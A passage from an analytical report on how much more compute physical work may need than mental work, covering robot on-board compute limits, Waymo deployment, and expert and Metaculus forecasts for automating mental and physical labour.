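Developers have several ways around this. Figure's Helix, as the company described it in 2025, splits the work between two networks. One with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and another with 80 million adjusts the body's movements 200 times a second. A robot can also send less urgent decisions, such as which pan to wash first, to a data centre. It has to compute fast reactions on board, because a wireless connection adds delay and sometimes fails.

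The limit can raise the training requirement too. In Waymo's scaling experiments, the best number of training examples grew as compute to the power of about 0.44. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples times the size of the model, so the best model size should grow as compute to the power of about 0.56. With three more OOMs of training compute, the best model would be nearly 50 times larger. If that model can't run in time, developers have to keep the small one and either train it on far more examples or train it to copy the large one. Either way, they may need more compute to reach the same performance.

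On-board computers may not catch up quickly. Thor's predecessor, from 2022, read 205 gigabytes a second, so this speed rose by only a third in about three years, far more slowly than training compute. A forecast based only on training compute could therefore be too early for mobile robots that need large networks for fast movements. The limit is less serious for factory arms, which can use mains power and a computer in the next room, and for cars, which can carry a much larger computer than a humanoid can.

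### Delays from law, cost and demand

Machines may be absent from a job for reasons unrelated to AI. Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and regulators ended those trips a year later.

Costs and demand can also delay automation. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, but drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger and so could not charge for them. Aitu expects its sewing-factory robots to pay for themselves in about 18 months, and Xinhua notes that garment makers have trouble finding workers. In a country with lower wages and plenty of tailors, the same robot might not be worth buying.

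Deployment can also make automation look more advanced than it is. Waymo's remote staff help cars that run into problems, and warehouse robots pass difficult items to people. These arrangements make business sense at a success rate of 99%, but people still do the remaining 1% of the work, and full automation has to include it.

The 25 years between the Carnegie Mellon minivan and Waymo's first public rides can't be converted into a value of k, because they include time spent developing sensors and maps, collecting data, further reducing rare errors, getting permission and raising money.

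## Forecasts that date physical and mental work separately

Anyone who forecasts one date for mental work and a later one for physical work has estimated the delay that k would cause. The delay is k divided by the yearly growth in effective compute, so multiplying the delay by that growth gives the implied k. However, few forecasters publish both dates, and the best-known gap between two automation dates isn't clearly about physical work.

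### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. The table shows when the combined answers gave each task a 50% chance of being feasible.

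| Task | Kind | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | physical | 10 or less |
| Building any LEGO set from its instructions | physical | 10 or less |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | physical | 10 or less |
| Wiring a new house | physical | 17 |
| Researching and writing a good machine-learning paper | mental | 19 |
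| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | mental | 22 |
| Solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | mental | 27 |

The researchers expected AI to manage the hardest physical task on the list ten years before the hardest mental one. Taken literally, at 1.2 OOMs a year, that gap implies a k of −12. However, the list has only a handful of physical tasks, and one of them, wiring a new house, is easier than repairing the pipes in an old one.

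Their views on whole occupations were similar. Grace and colleagues asked some participants to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Healthcare includes surgeons, but the building and repair trades were not in the top five. The respondents work in computing themselves, and people may overrate the difficulty of work they know well.

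An earlier survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), doesn't show a consistent delay for physical tasks either. The respondents expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in shops by 2031, write a bestseller by 2049 and perform surgery by 2053.

The changes between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, are more suggestive. Leaving out the most extreme answers, the expected date for automating AI researchers moved 22 years earlier, the date for surgeons six years, and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. Researchers apparently didn't expect better language models to help much with driving. But their date for proving theorems didn't move either, and their date for the 5 km race moved more than three years earlier.

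### The 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues also asked about automation as a whole, in two ways. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

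Both definitions include plumbing, and both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so the 69 years between the two dates are a poor measure of the time it takes to automate manual work. Reading them that way would make k about 83, at 1.2 OOMs a year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that different participants answered the two questions, so few if any individuals gave both dates.

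Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The people asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs and named one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions. People may also picture physical handling when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, part of the 69-year gap would reflect a physical delay, but we can't tell from the survey how much. The gap is also far smaller at lower probabilities, with a 10% chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations.

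### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, comes closest to a direct comparison. Its users forecast when a "weakly general" AI will pass a set of tests that need no robot, and when a "general" AI will pass a set that includes a robotics condition. In February 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed median forecasts of October 2027 for the weakly general AI and July 2032 for the general one, a gap of 4.8 years.

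Physical work explains only part of that gap, because the general version also has harder mental tests. Its robotics condition requires the system to be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, which takes dexterity but is much less demanding than a plumber's job. The forecasts also change quickly. By July 2025, the median of 1,663 Metaculus forecasters on the weak version had moved up to May 2027.

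The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey's results for April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen would push the experts' median to about 2057. Because the definition excludes physical work, estimating k from these dates would also require a matching date for robots.

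In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it within ten. Erdil doesn't give a separate date for physical work either. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, expects AI to surpass almost all human intellectual labour in "a handful of years" and treats the reshaping of the physical world as a later question.

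Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report is the source of the published training requirements, gives dates for both mental and physical work. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to be able to carry on AI research without people in the next couple of years. She expects AI to matter more to the research than people do a couple of years after that, and people to only slow it down within another year, which puts the automation of AI research at around 2031. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she thinks it more likely than not that within ten years there will be "self-sufficient" AI, which could run and expand its own mines, power plants and chip factories if every human died. The gap between her two dates is therefore at most about five years.

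Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI will take 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it arrives in the first 20. He expects AI to be able to run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots can do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. He meant this as a rough guess, but it clearly separates mental from physical work.

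| Forecast | Physical work included | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks, 1,714 answers | yes | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues, all occupations, 774 answers | yes | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| Metaculus, weak version, 1,523 forecasters | no | October 2027 | middle half from December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, general version | yes, one robotics condition | July 2032 | not given |
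| Erdil, remote work | no | about 2045 | 30% chance by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | no | 2050, if before 2100 | middle half from 2039 to 2065 |
| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | yes | 2036 or earlier | not given |
| Lee, self-sufficient AI | yes | about 2076 | under 10% by 2046 |

The delay for physical work can't be estimated by subtracting one group's date from another's, because the groups' forecasts differ too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put non-physical work at 2050, three years later than the AI researchers of 2023 put all work, but this isn't evidence that physical work will be automated first. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of 421 forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence, apparently including robotics, by 2030. That is 20 years before the institute's date for non-physical work alone, a difference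 several times the physical delay on Metaculus.

### From years to orders of magnitude

Only three of the gaps come from a single group or person. The next table converts those three at three rates of growth in effective compute: the slow average from Davidson's simple calculation, a rate close to the current one, and the rate in the last year of his simulation, when AI does much of the research.

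| Gap | Years | k at 0.5 OOMs a year | k at 1.2 | k at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak to general AI | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Cotra, AI research to self-sufficient AI | up to 5 | up to 2.5 | up to 6 | up to 12.5 |
| Lee, AI directing people to capable robots | 10 or more | 5 or more | 12 or more | 25 or more |

Faster compute growth shortens the delay for a given k. It also means that a given delay implies a larger k, because compute rises further in the meantime. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed everything up but still expects a five-year wait for robots is therefore implying either that k is enormous or that the wait has another cause.

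An enormous k is hard to believe because *GATE*'s limits on chips and algorithms allow only 5.8 OOMs of growth above its default requirement, and every figure in the last column is far larger. If compute grew by 2.5 OOMs a year, it would reach that ceiling in a little over two years, and more training compute couldn't explain the rest of the wait.

Cotra expects the AI produced by automated research to learn new skills, including operating robots, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, the delay would mainly come from deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control. Because this explanation has little to do with training compute, her gap of up to five years is compatible with a k of zero.

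The manufacturing delay could easily be that long. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, the total number built would pass 100 million in early 2032. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He also doubts that the prototype exists, because current hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human ones, and a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out in a week.

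Metaculus' paid forecasters have a similar disagreement in *Laborers and Movers*, a 2026 forecast of employment in manual jobs. One expects several companies to sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Another points out that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however capable they are.

Erdil expects little acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, so the middle column fits his view better than the last one. But he bases his date for remote work on the AI industry's revenue and on the runtime compute needed to match all human brains. Even if he gave a date for physical work, the gap between the two dates might reflect the cost of running robots rather than the compute needed to train them.

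All three gaps are therefore closer to upper limits on k than to estimates of it, whatever the growth rate. To estimate k, a modeller would first have to subtract the years spent on better robot hands, factories and data. None of the forecasters gives those years separately.

### How good these forecasts are

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than its subject does. Grace and colleagues asked half of their participants for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and the other half for its probability by certain years. The answers came to 17 years for one half and 34 for the other, a 17-year difference that is more than three times the Metaculus gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does.

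Past forecasts have been wrong by just as much. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045, but it was doing so by 2026. They also expected it to solve a famous open problem in 2050, but the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Forecasts about physical tasks have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* notes that predictions about self-driving cars were notoriously optimistic, while predictions for many artificial tasks, the category that includes games, were too pessimistic. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He made a similar mistake when he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots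 were about to be everywhere. Forecasts about running were too pessimistic. Researchers had thought that a humanoid win over 5 km might take until the early 2030s, but a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in 2026.

Correcting one date can change the sign of k. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems, which implies a k of −6 at 1.2 OOMs a year. If wiring still takes until 2040, it will come 14 years after the theorems, and the same calculation gives a k of about 17. Theorems aren't the hardest mental work, so neither number is a good estimate of k, but the 23-OOM difference between them shows that the method can't settle much.

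The forecasts also draw on evidence about robots. Erdil cites Moravec's paradox when he argues that AI will need a lot of compute to do all remote work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* expects office jobs to be automated first because general-purpose robotics has progressed slowly, and Lee relies on his years of reporting on cars and delivery robots. A modeller who has already used the history of robotics to choose k would count that evidence twice by adding these forecasts.

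A more useful forecast would separate the robot's control from its body. Cotra thinks software is the main limit on today's humanoids, as it was for self-driving cars, while Lee puts more weight on their hands, batteries and repair bills. If Cotra is right, existing humanoids should become much more useful as their software improves.
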